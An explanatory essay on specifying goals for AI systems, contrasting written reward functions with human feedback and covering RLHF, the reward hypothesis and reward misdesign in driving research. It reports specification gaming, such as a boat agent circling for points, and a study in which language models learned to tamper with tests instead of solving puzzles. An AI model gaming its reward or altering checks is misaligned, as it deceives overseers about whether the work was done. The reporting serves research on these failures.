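# Writing a Reward Function or Giving Feedback: Two Ways to Tell an AI System What a Person Wants

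## What a reward function is, and what feedback would replace

People tell AI systems what they want either by writing the goal down before the work starts or by reacting to what the system does. Most real use mixes the two, but they assume different things about where a clear goal comes from. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend) disagree about how far to trust each.

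A teacher with a week off in October asks an AI assistant to plan it. The teacher could write an instruction asking for somewhere warm, under 900 euros, with no early flights and some walking. Or they could type "plan me a week off" and respond to the assistant's proposals. Would the teacher learn anything about what they want by writing the instruction, for instance that they care less about warmth than about getting away from other people? Could they get an equally good week without it, by turning down proposals until one is right?

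### Policies, rewards and returns

The most exact kind of written goal comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the system, which researchers call the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A *reward function* is the rule that produces those numbers. A *policy* maps each situation to the agent's action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

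The usual total is the *return*, a discounted sum:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. The value of γ is part of the stated goal. Suppose a holiday planner earns one reward for each of seven days. With γ at 0.5, the seventh day counts for a sixty-fourth as much as the first, and a policy that spends the whole budget in the first few days can earn the highest return.

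Small omissions have similar effects. A designer who wants a robot to escape a maze quickly might give it a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. A slow escape then gets the same reward as a fast one, so training doesn't favor faster escapes. Subtracting 1 for every step fixes this.

All of this assumes that a sum of numbers can stand for a goal. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace that assumption back through economics and control theory and distinguish two premises within it, that human preferences exist and that people can measure all of them. They point out that the mathematics was developed on problems with a clear definition of success, such as minimising the energy a physical system uses. For a goal such as a good week off, somebody has to supply that definition first.

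A reward function is one kind of *up-front specification*, meaning any statement of the goal that someone fixes before the work starts. Other kinds include program code, lists of software requirements, and contracts, which economists call incomplete if they leave some circumstances out. A *rubric*, a written list of criteria for grading an output, is also an up-front specification. The teacher's rubric might give points for price, travel time and hours outdoors. Rubrics have lately become a source of rewards for language models, and *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of that work, contrasts them with models that give one overall score without making the reasons clear. A training algorithm has only the numbers it receives, whereas a judge reading a contract can ask what the parties meant.

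### Reacting instead of writing

*Iterative supervision* means steering a system by repeatedly judging what it has done or proposes to do, without fully stating the goal beforehand. The teacher can choose between two plans or rate a single plan, say four out of five. They can also correct a plan, swapping Tuesday's museum for a walk, or demonstrate by planning one day and letting the assistant plan the rest in a similar way.

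There is no sharp line between giving feedback and writing a reward function. A person can finish a demonstration before the work starts, just as they can with a reward function. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six forms of feedback. One of them, descriptive feedback, is close to writing a reward function because the person assigns a reward to a whole class of situations and actions.

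These forms also take different amounts of effort. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some feedback requires people to imagine a better course of action and then supply it. Comparing options only requires them to recognize the better one. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one of the main reasons the approach works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

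In principle, comparisons can also reveal more than demonstrations or corrections. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for rewards that are a weighted sum of features. A demonstration shows only that one course of action is better than the others available from the same starting point, and a correction compares two courses that share a starting point. A comparison can involve any two courses of action, so a full set of comparisons rules out more candidate reward functions. However, the proof applies to comparisons that cover every possible course of action, which nobody provides in practice.

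A comparison doesn't show whether either option is good. For example, a teacher who picks Malta over Oslo may want neither. Lambert observes that the preferred answer in a training set is often only better than the alternative.

### From comparisons to a reward model

In an ordinary conversation, the teacher's reactions become part of the text the assistant uses to produce its next proposal, without any retraining. Training a system on human judgments is harder, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can score all of it.

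Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this with a *reward model*, a network that learns from human judgments to predict how a person would score behaviour. Its predictions then serve as the reward. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. The agent acted and improved its policy against the current reward model while raters compared clips of its behaviour and an algorithm refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Raters judged less than one percent of the agent's interactions. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

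The step from choices to scores uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If R(a) and R(b) are the scores of two options, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp R(a) / (exp R(a) + exp R(b))

where exp x is the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Give one holiday plan a score of 2 and another a score of 1. Then exp 2 is about 7.39 and exp 1 about 2.72, and 7.39 divided by 10.11 is 0.73. The model predicts that the teacher will pick the higher-scoring plan 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same answer, since, as Lambert stresses, only the difference between scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts who will win.

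Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation. The algorithm starts with the person's choices and looks for the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. If the teacher picks the plan that scored 2, the penalty is 0.31. If they pick the other one, it is 1.31, and the algorithm moves the two scores closer together.

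The formula can't represent some ordinary preferences. If someone prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to a city, and the city to the coast, no set of scores can match those preferences, because the coast would have to score higher than itself. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, lists other problems: preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on how someone frames the question, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming that a rater answers at random one time in ten.

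Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure as a loop of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy against it. They list as one advantage that people can communicate a goal without writing a reward function by hand. The procedure still uses a reward function, but it is fitted to people's feedback instead of written by a person, and the agent maximises it much as before.

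### The boat that never finished

A video game is the standard illustration of why someone might want to replace a reward function's author. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

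The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets again and again, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. The researchers had used the game's own score as the reward function, and it had looked right.

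The score was a *proxy*, the objective the system is given rather than what the person values. The circling was *specification gaming*, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define in *Specification gaming* (2020) as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

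Krakovna and colleagues add that a weak learning algorithm may never find the loophole, and so may end up closer to the intended behaviour than a strong one. A reward function that is good enough now may therefore stop being good enough as algorithms improve.

Language models can also exploit a proxy for what people want. Lu Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small environment, Countdown-Code, in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the test that checks the solution. Passing the test is a proxy for solving the puzzle correctly, so the researchers can measure how often a model cheats by comparing the two. Models learned to cheat even when only a small fraction of their fine-tuning examples contained cheating.

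OpenAI's researchers suggested correcting the boat's behavior with demonstrations and human feedback, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. That is easy to believe here, because anyone who watches the burning boat for ten seconds can tell that something is wrong. It is less clear whether feedback would work in general, because an agent can also game a learned reward.

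### What the person wants, what they state, what the system learns

The boat's trainers specified something other than what they wanted. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three kinds of specification. The *ideal specification* is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug across a room in reasonable time without breaking anything. The *design specification* is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a distance from objects and penalises slowness. The *revealed specification* is what the robot actually does.

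A system's behaviour can differ from what its designer wanted in two ways. If the design specification leaves out something the designer wanted, the goal is misstated. If the specification is right but the system still ends up pursuing something else, the goal is wrongly learned, which researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a well-known example: an agent was correctly rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, but the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent learned to go to the end of the level. Both failures can happen at once.

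*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, demonstrates the point in several kinds of system. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a positive reward for each correct visit and a negative one for each wrong visit. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent received high reward by following it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, skilfully avoiding every obstacle, even though it could observe its reward falling further below zero.

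The two failures need different repairs, as another of their experiments shows. An agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and shields protected it from monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. The reward function was correct, so rewriting it would not have helped. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

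*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) reports the same thing in language models trained on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but on a test with shuffled options, the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82 to 31 percent, where guessing would give 25, and it chose A 94 percent of the time. Some models could still solve the problems. In about two thirds of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, the reasoning reached the right result, but the model then chose the wrong letter. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 family were mostly unaffected, so training with correct rewards can cause this problem but does not always do so.

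The goal a system learns depends on more than its current reward. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in simple mazes on more than 100 training sequences, rewarding them for reaching an object such as a red cross. They then had the agents choose between pairs of objects they had not encountered together. The agents' choices depended more on shape than on colour, and preferences learned early in training persisted through a later stage with a different goal.

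Feedback has this problem too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to judge computer code from labels that are always correct. The system may learn to predict whether the code works or what the human engineer would say about it, and both fit the training data. The teacher has the same problem if every plan they approved happened to be both quiet and by the sea. The assistant may have learned either preference, and only its response to a quiet week inland or a crowded one on the coast would show which.

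## The case for writing the goal down first

If the teacher had written "somewhere quiet, by the sea or not", the assistant would not have had to guess whether they cared about the quiet or the sea. Anyone can read a written goal before the system acts, work out what would score well, and object. The teacher's partner might see a rubric that gives 30 points for hours outdoors and 5 for price, and say the weights should be reversed. To choose those numbers, the teacher also had to decide how much time outdoors mattered compared with price, which "some walking, not too expensive" left open.

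A written goal can also lead a system to find good behaviour that a judge wouldn't recognise. Nobody needs to know the best move to give a chess program a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design, Knox argues that a well-formulated problem can lead to performance far beyond what people could demonstrate or pick out by comparing. Knox also recommends rewards whose total has a plain meaning. The chess program's average return is its chance of winning, and if the maze's only reward is −1 per step, the average return is the negative of the average number of steps taken.

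### The reward hypothesis

Winning and arriving are unusually simple goals, but in 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed that rewards can capture every other goal too. According to his *reward hypothesis*, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives, which is the average total across everything that might happen, weighted by how likely it is. Reward in this sense is different from pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who trains through pain for a later goal.

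If the hypothesis holds, some reward function expresses whatever the teacher wants from a week off, and they only have to find it. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly when it holds. They define a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything the agent observes and does from start to finish. Since an agent rarely knows how its actions will turn out, the preferences must also cover gambles between histories. A reward function can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

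### Five conditions on a goal

*Completeness* requires the teacher to be able to compare every pair of options. Given Malta and Oslo, they may prefer one or be indifferent, meaning equally happy with either, but they can't say the two are incomparable.

*Transitivity* requires that someone who prefers Malta to Oslo and Oslo to Rome also prefer Malta to Rome. A written reward therefore can't represent the circular preference among coast, mountains and city, just as Bradley–Terry scores can't.

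*Independence* concerns gambles that have an outcome in common. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana chooses between two coins with the same chance of heads. Both coins pay chocolate on tails, but on heads one pays an apple and the other a banana. Independence requires the person to choose the apple coin, however small the chance of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin and hidden the result. If it landed on tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed on heads, the apple coin pays the better prize.

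Many people still break independence. In the best-known case, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people choose a sure million over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also choose a 10 percent chance of five million over an 11 percent chance of one million. The second choice differs from the first only in replacing an 89 percent chance of a million, which both options shared, with an 89 percent chance of nothing. Someone who stands by both choices values certainty itself, which no way of scoring the sums of money can express.

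*Continuity* requires that if the teacher prefers Malta to staying home, and staying home to a week in hospital, then some gamble between Malta and hospital is exactly as good to them as staying home. They can't hold that no risk of hospital, however tiny, is worth taking. The numbers also come from gambles like this. Following the construction that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh set out, we can give Malta 1 and the hospital 0. If the teacher finds staying home exactly as good as a 98 percent chance of Malta and a 2 percent chance of hospital, staying home gets 0.98.

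Those four axioms are enough to assign a number to each whole history. But a reward function has to score each step from the agent's latest experience alone, so Bowling and colleagues add another axiom, *temporal indifference*. For example, a coin toss might decide between a week in Malta and a wet week in a tent, with a day stuck at an airport before one of them. Without discounting, the teacher must not care which week gets the airport day. With discounting, the extra day shrinks the difference in value between any two weeks that might follow it, always by the same factor.

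So what has already happened can't change how the teacher ranks what comes next. A teacher who likes variety breaks this rule, because they want the beach after a day of museums and museums after a day at the beach. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with the same structure. A simple fix is to include yesterday's activity in the description of today's situation, so that the reward can depend on it. This requires the writer to name every part of the past that matters.

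The *Markov Reward Theorem* ties the axioms to rewards ("Markov" means that each reward depends only on the latest step). If someone's preferences satisfy all five, there is a reward r and a discount γ, which may differ from step to step, such that the value u of any history obeys

u(a step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest)

and one gamble has a higher expected value than another exactly when the person prefers it. If the preferences break even one axiom, no such reward exists. The rewards are unique apart from their scale, so doubling them all changes nothing. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, add that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. It gets one from the preferences that the whole set of rewards produces.

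By 2025 researchers were describing the hypothesis as settled in this sense, for example in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025). The result is encouraging for someone whose preferences fit the axioms, because there is one right answer to find and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that builds it from those preferences. It helps less if someone hasn't formed the preferences yet, since the theorem takes them as given.

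### A one-in-six chance of crashing

Even so, trying out numbers can show people preferences they hadn't noticed. In an example from Knox, a self-driving car can reach its destination for a reward of 10, crash for −50, or stay parked for 0. The order looks right. Now suppose the car would crash on one trip in ten. The expected return of setting out is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

which beats 0, so a system that maximises this reward will set out. Few passengers would. If q is the risk of a crash, driving and staying parked come out equal when 10(1 − q) − 50q = 0, which makes q one in six. Whoever wrote the three numbers has approved every trip safer than that, probably without knowing it.

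The writer can also use the same calculation to find the penalty that matches an acceptable crash rate. Suppose they would accept at most one crash in a thousand trips. With success still worth 10, the reward for a crash, C, has to satisfy 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × C = 0, so C is −9,990, about two hundred times the original penalty. The writer may then notice that someone who drives twice a day makes a thousand trips in less than a year and a half, and decide that one crash in a thousand is far too many. One in a million would require a reward of about −10 million. A writer who had only written "safety comes first" would have had no reason to do these calculations.

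Other parts of the problem involve similar commitments. Driving systems often act ten times a second. Knox calculates that at this rate, with γ at 0.99, an event about 46 seconds away keeps only 1 percent of its weight, so a crash a minute ahead hardly counts. Some training algorithms also clip large rewards. If an algorithm clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, the carefully chosen −9,990 would become −1, and a car that crashed on nearly half its trips would score above a parked one.

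### What driving researchers wrote

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran checks like these on the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving, ten of them in depth. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher score. This mistake is easy to make. If a reward function gives 1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash, a car that completes four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a parked car scores 0.

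The other two rewards ranked crashing below staying parked but still tolerated frequent crashes. One, from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections with a blocked view, gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision, and a small penalty per step. Without the step penalty, a car that crashed once in eleven attempts would break even. Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. The human figures are rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but the gap is too large to depend on those details.

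Setting a low penalty for crashes has a practical defence, because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if each crash loses it thousands of points. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start with a policy that already drives better, or set the penalty low at first and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 papers rewarded ways of driving as well as results, which is called *reward shaping*. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and one penalised it for changing lanes, which would discourage it from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. They studied eight of the 13 in depth, and none of those eight separated the shaping rewards from the actual goal. Knox and colleagues advise people to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them.

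This record is a problem for the view that writing a goal down makes it clear, since the researchers had written their goals and most of what they wrote was wrong. But Knox and colleagues found the errors by reading, arithmetic and correspondence, without training any cars, which is the kind of inspection a written goal is supposed to allow. Some of this inspection is also possible with learned rewards. Anyone can check whether a reward model scores a crash above a parked car, but if it does, there is no list of terms in which to look for the cause.

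Only one of the ten papers fully described its problem, meaning the reward, the discount, the conditions that end a drive and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues urge researchers to write all of this out, partly for readers and partly because the exercise itself "may provide insights". They didn't test that conjecture, but they had a similar experience themselves. When they tried to define progress as the share of the route completed, they saw that a taxi service that always stops halfway would score the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would much prefer the second service for their own commutes. Their definition had left out that a ride's value to a passenger depends on where it ends.

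All eight research groups that explained how they chose their rewards had used trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues object that this can fit the reward to one algorithm in one setting. They make an exception for cases where watching the car changes the designer's understanding of the goal, and so concede that some of that understanding comes from watching the car rather than from writing the goal down.

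### Goods that don't share a scale

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) use the theorem to warn that anyone who writes a reward function makes their goal obey the five axioms, whether or not it did before. They worry most about completeness, because there may be no common measure for things like a walk on the beach and breakfast. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's point that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a similar worry about politics, citing Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, a single utility function has to weight them arbitrarily, contradict itself or leave some of them out.

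Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates the difference with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. If the student were indifferent, any slight improvement to one option would decide the matter, but a chance to contribute a little more to the fight would not decide it. A reward function would therefore be wrong whether it gave the two options equal or unequal scores. A minority of philosophers think that there is a right answer in such cases and that the student just doesn't know it. On that view, a reward function could still be correct, but he couldn't tell which one.

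*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a more technical objection to adding up weighted objectives. Suppose the teacher scores three holidays for quiet and for sights. One gets 10 and 0, another gets 0 and 10, and a balanced one gets 4 and 4. If the weights add up to 1, one of the lopsided holidays always scores at least 5, while the balanced one scores 4. No choice of weights will select the balanced holiday, though it may be the one the teacher wants. Taking the lower of the two scores would select it, so this example counts against weighted sums, not against using a single number in general.

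Weighted sums also let a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a high enough score for usefulness can offset a severe safety violation. In the driving example, five successful trips make up for a crash. A person might instead think that safety should always come first, with comfort only breaking ties. Vamplew and colleagues call this a lexicographic ordering and note that a single number can't represent it.

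### Prices, limits and separate scores

As Wang describes, planning software in autonomous vehicles usually combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use in a weighted sum. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is a defensible ethical judgement. Someone who favors writing the goal down can answer that the car will trade these things off in any case, and that written weights at least let other people see how much of one it gives up for another.

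Knox and colleagues suggest money as the common unit, and were surprised by how much of the conversion governments had already done. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes a one-in-a-million cut in someone's risk of death worth $11.60. People may find the figure repugnant, but they can dispute it. If Sartre's student set a price, though, he would be recording a decision he had just made rather than a preference he already had.

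Vamplew and colleagues propose giving the system a separate reward for each objective. The system learns policies for many possible trade-offs, and people choose among them once they can see the options. They don't expect anyone to get the rewards right the first time, so an overseer reviews the outcomes and adjusts the trade-off, often without retraining. People still have to decide which trade-off they want. In one case Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, discarded any rule that another matched or beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. Wang adds that this kind of filter doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both survive it, since each offers something the other doesn't.

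A person can also include a limit in the goal, such as "Enjoy the week as much as possible, at an average cost of no more than 900 euros." This is clear enough, but Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can break both independence and continuity. In a holiday version of their argument, one plan costs 900 euros and offers 5 units of enjoyment, while another costs 1,000 and offers 8. The second plan exceeds the limit, so the first is better. But suppose the teacher flips a coin to decide whether to travel at all, and spends nothing and enjoys nothing if they stay home. The average costs fall to 450 and 500 euros, both within the limit, and the average enjoyment falls to 2.5 and 4, so the more expensive plan is now better. The independence axiom rules out this reversal. The teacher can either drop the axiom or ask whether they really meant to limit the average cost.

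The theorem therefore limits what reward functions can express, not what can be written down. Abel and Ho list languages that express more than rewards do, including constraints, lexicographic orderings and temporal logic, which can state that one thing must happen before another. Principles in ordinary prose are more flexible still, though *The Specification Trap* objects that they don't settle which principle comes first in a given case. Reward functions have stayed popular partly because they are easy to compute with.

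Wang sketches a way to keep reward functions and still allow for hard choices. The system would hold several functions with slightly different weights, and would act on a preference only when all of them ranked the options the same way. Say Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona the reverse. Lisbon wins with 55 percent of the weight on price, but Barcelona wins with 45 percent, so the system reports a hard choice. Raising Lisbon's price score to 8.2 changes neither result, as it should if the two cities are incomparable. Wang hasn't tested whether this would work in practice, and accepts that a car can't hand every hard choice back to its driver. The person still has to write down which weights are acceptable.

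Comparisons don't avoid the problem either. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that researchers who collect preference data generally make raters choose between two options, without letting them answer that the two can't be compared. Wang notes that if the teacher picks Lisbon over Barcelona, they may prefer it, have picked at random, or have talked themselves into a preference on the spot. The choice looks the same in all three cases. Someone who writes the goal in words can at least add that they don't know how to compare the two.

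## The case for judging behaviour instead of describing goals

Someone who can't say how Lisbon compares with Barcelona may still see at a glance that a proposed week-long trip is wrong. The case for feedback depends on three premises: people can recognise good behaviour that they can't describe, they can make enough judgments without spending too much time or money, and a system can generalise from those judgments to situations that nobody judged. The argument needs all three. For example, if the teacher had to reject ten thousand bad trips to find a good one, they would do better to write down what they want.

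### A rule for every situation

Rohin Shah, one of the DeepMind researchers behind the experiment with the coloured spheres, argued against hand-written rewards in an interview with the podcast TalkRL. Reinforcement learning treats a reward function as a statement of the best behaviour in every possible circumstance. Shah points out that no author has thought of every circumstance, let alone checked what the function would reward in each. Learning from human feedback only requires people to say what the system should do in a few particular situations, and an algorithm then trains an agent to fit their answers.

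Some goals are hard to program even for a single situation. Shah helped run BASALT, a competition set in the video game Minecraft, in which one task was to make a waterfall and take a picture of it. The system receives a grid of pixels, and Shah would not know how to write a program that finds a waterfall in it. But anyone can tell whether a picture shows a waterfall, and a network can learn the concept from enough labelled images.

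Contestants could use any method, including a hand-written reward. The winning team programmed much of its system by hand and relied on human examples for the parts it couldn't program, such as a network that learned to navigate by copying demonstrations. The podcast's host put the team's labelled images at more than 80,000. A team with a more general learning method finished close behind.

One objection to Shah's main point is that a learned reward model also scores every possible situation, and nobody checks all of those scores either. Asking people about particular situations spares them from imagining the others, but the learner still has to estimate scores for those.

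### How a robot learned to backflip

Earlier researchers had trained agents using human comparisons, but only on much simpler tasks. The 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could work with large neural networks, and today's use of human feedback in training is based on them.

The loop of acting, comparing and refitting starts with an untrained agent that moves at random. Raters compare clips of these movements, and their answers produce a first, crude reward model for the agent to practise against. Besides choosing the better clip, raters can call a tie or say they can't tell. They answer questions less often as training goes on, with the rate roughly halving when the agent's total practice doubles.

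The researchers chose which pairs to show by fitting three reward models to different samples of the answers and asking about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They aimed to use the rater's time where an answer would teach the system most, but on some tasks this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Each clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum of the rewards that the model gives to its steps. The researchers' allowance for random answers then lowers a prediction of 0.73 to

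0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71

The prediction never rises above 0.95, however far apart the two scores are. One mistaken answer from a rater therefore has little effect on scores that hundreds of other answers support.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers mostly used tasks that already had a reward function, and hid it from the agent. They blacked out the score in Atari games. They also let episodes continue after a robot fell over, since ending them would have revealed that falling was bad.

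On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the hidden reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agents learned a lot in most games and matched or beat ordinary training in some. In Qbert, however, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, human comparisons worked better than training on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so it rarely scores, but the raters gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

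The researchers then tried behaviours for which nobody had written a reward, and made the comparisons themselves. The one-legged backflipping robot needed 900 comparisons before it could land upright and flip again. A second robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. With about 1,300, the Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars, though changes in the scenery disrupted this. There was no score to check these results against, so the evidence is the videos, in which people can see behaviours such as the backflip.

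This is good evidence that comparisons can replace a hand-written reward function, but weaker evidence that people can recognise what they can't describe, because the paid raters had written instructions. For a robot called Ant, their instructions were to prefer clips of it standing upright and to use speed only to break ties. Somebody had therefore put the goal into words, as a kind of strict ordering that a single number can't represent. The raters turned this ordering into comparisons, and the reward model turned those into approximate numbers. On this task, human comparisons clearly outperformed simulated ones based on the hidden reward, apparently because of the instruction about standing upright.

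The researchers who wanted a backflip could name the behaviour they wanted, but they couldn't turn it into a formula. The teacher who types "plan me a week off" may not be able to name the kind of week they want.

Human comparisons are now one part of a longer training process that also uses comparisons made by AI models and rewards for answers that a program can check. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies find that AI-generated preferences work about as well.

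### Learning what to achieve and learning how

A year after the backflip, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a research programme based on the same loop. In it, the reward model learns from the user's feedback *what* to achieve, and the agent learns *how* to achieve it by reinforcement learning.

The division matters because it is often hard to tell which actions led to a result. A Go player may win without knowing which of a hundred moves won the game. Teaching by demonstration requires knowing good moves already, and the system is unlikely to become much better than its teacher. A person who judges only results can leave the moves to the agent. Leike and colleagues want to leave room for something like move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. No human would have recommended it, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's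 favour.

Separating the reward model from the agent also helps developers tell which one causes bad behaviour, and lets them use the same reward model with a more capable agent without collecting all the feedback again.

In practice, people don't separate judging a result from judging the way of reaching it. The Enduro raters judged clips of less than two seconds, which are too short to show the result of a race, and they rewarded a way of reaching a good result. This helped, but Knox and colleagues criticised the same practice, called reward shaping, in hand-written driving rewards. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that people who give scores directly often shape rewards too.

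Leike and colleagues give a short argument that some reward function can capture everything the user wants. If there are any histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, a reward function can give the agent a reward every few steps as long as its history so far is one of them. The best policy will then stay within that set. This avoids the problem of the teacher who wants variety, since the reward can depend on the entire past. But the argument shows only that such a function exists, not how to find it from a realistic number of judgments.

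### When judging is harder than doing

Leike and colleagues, like Lambert, rely on the idea that judging a result is easier than producing one. In computer science, for example, finding a round trip that visits each of many towns exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed route takes moments. They make an exception for questions answered with just yes or no, where a judge has to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right. Asking for an explanation as well usually makes judging easier again, because following an explanation is easier than coming up with one.

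Other tasks are too hard for people to judge without help. Few people can read machine code, and nobody can tell what a new gene will do to an ecosystem over decades. Leike and colleagues suggest *recursive reward modeling*, in which people train simpler agents to help them judge more capable ones. Suppose someone wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop. People also train these assistants through feedback, and each assistant has an easier job than the agent writing the novel.

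Leike and colleagues raise two obvious weaknesses of the scheme. If nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, the writing agent may take that aspect in any direction. Mistakes by the assistants could also lead to larger mistakes in the agent they help to train. They left open whether those errors grow or shrink as the process repeats, and the claim that people can train systems to do things they can't judge themselves depends on the answer.

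### The price of an answer

Feedback looked cheap in the early experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so there was little to gain from reducing the feedback much further.

Judgments of language models' answers cost far more. As an example of a small contract, Lambert gives one for about $500,000, delivered over six weeks. Developers expect to discard much of the early batches. They also can't simply reuse old comparisons, because comparisons work best when the answers come from the current model or a closely related one.

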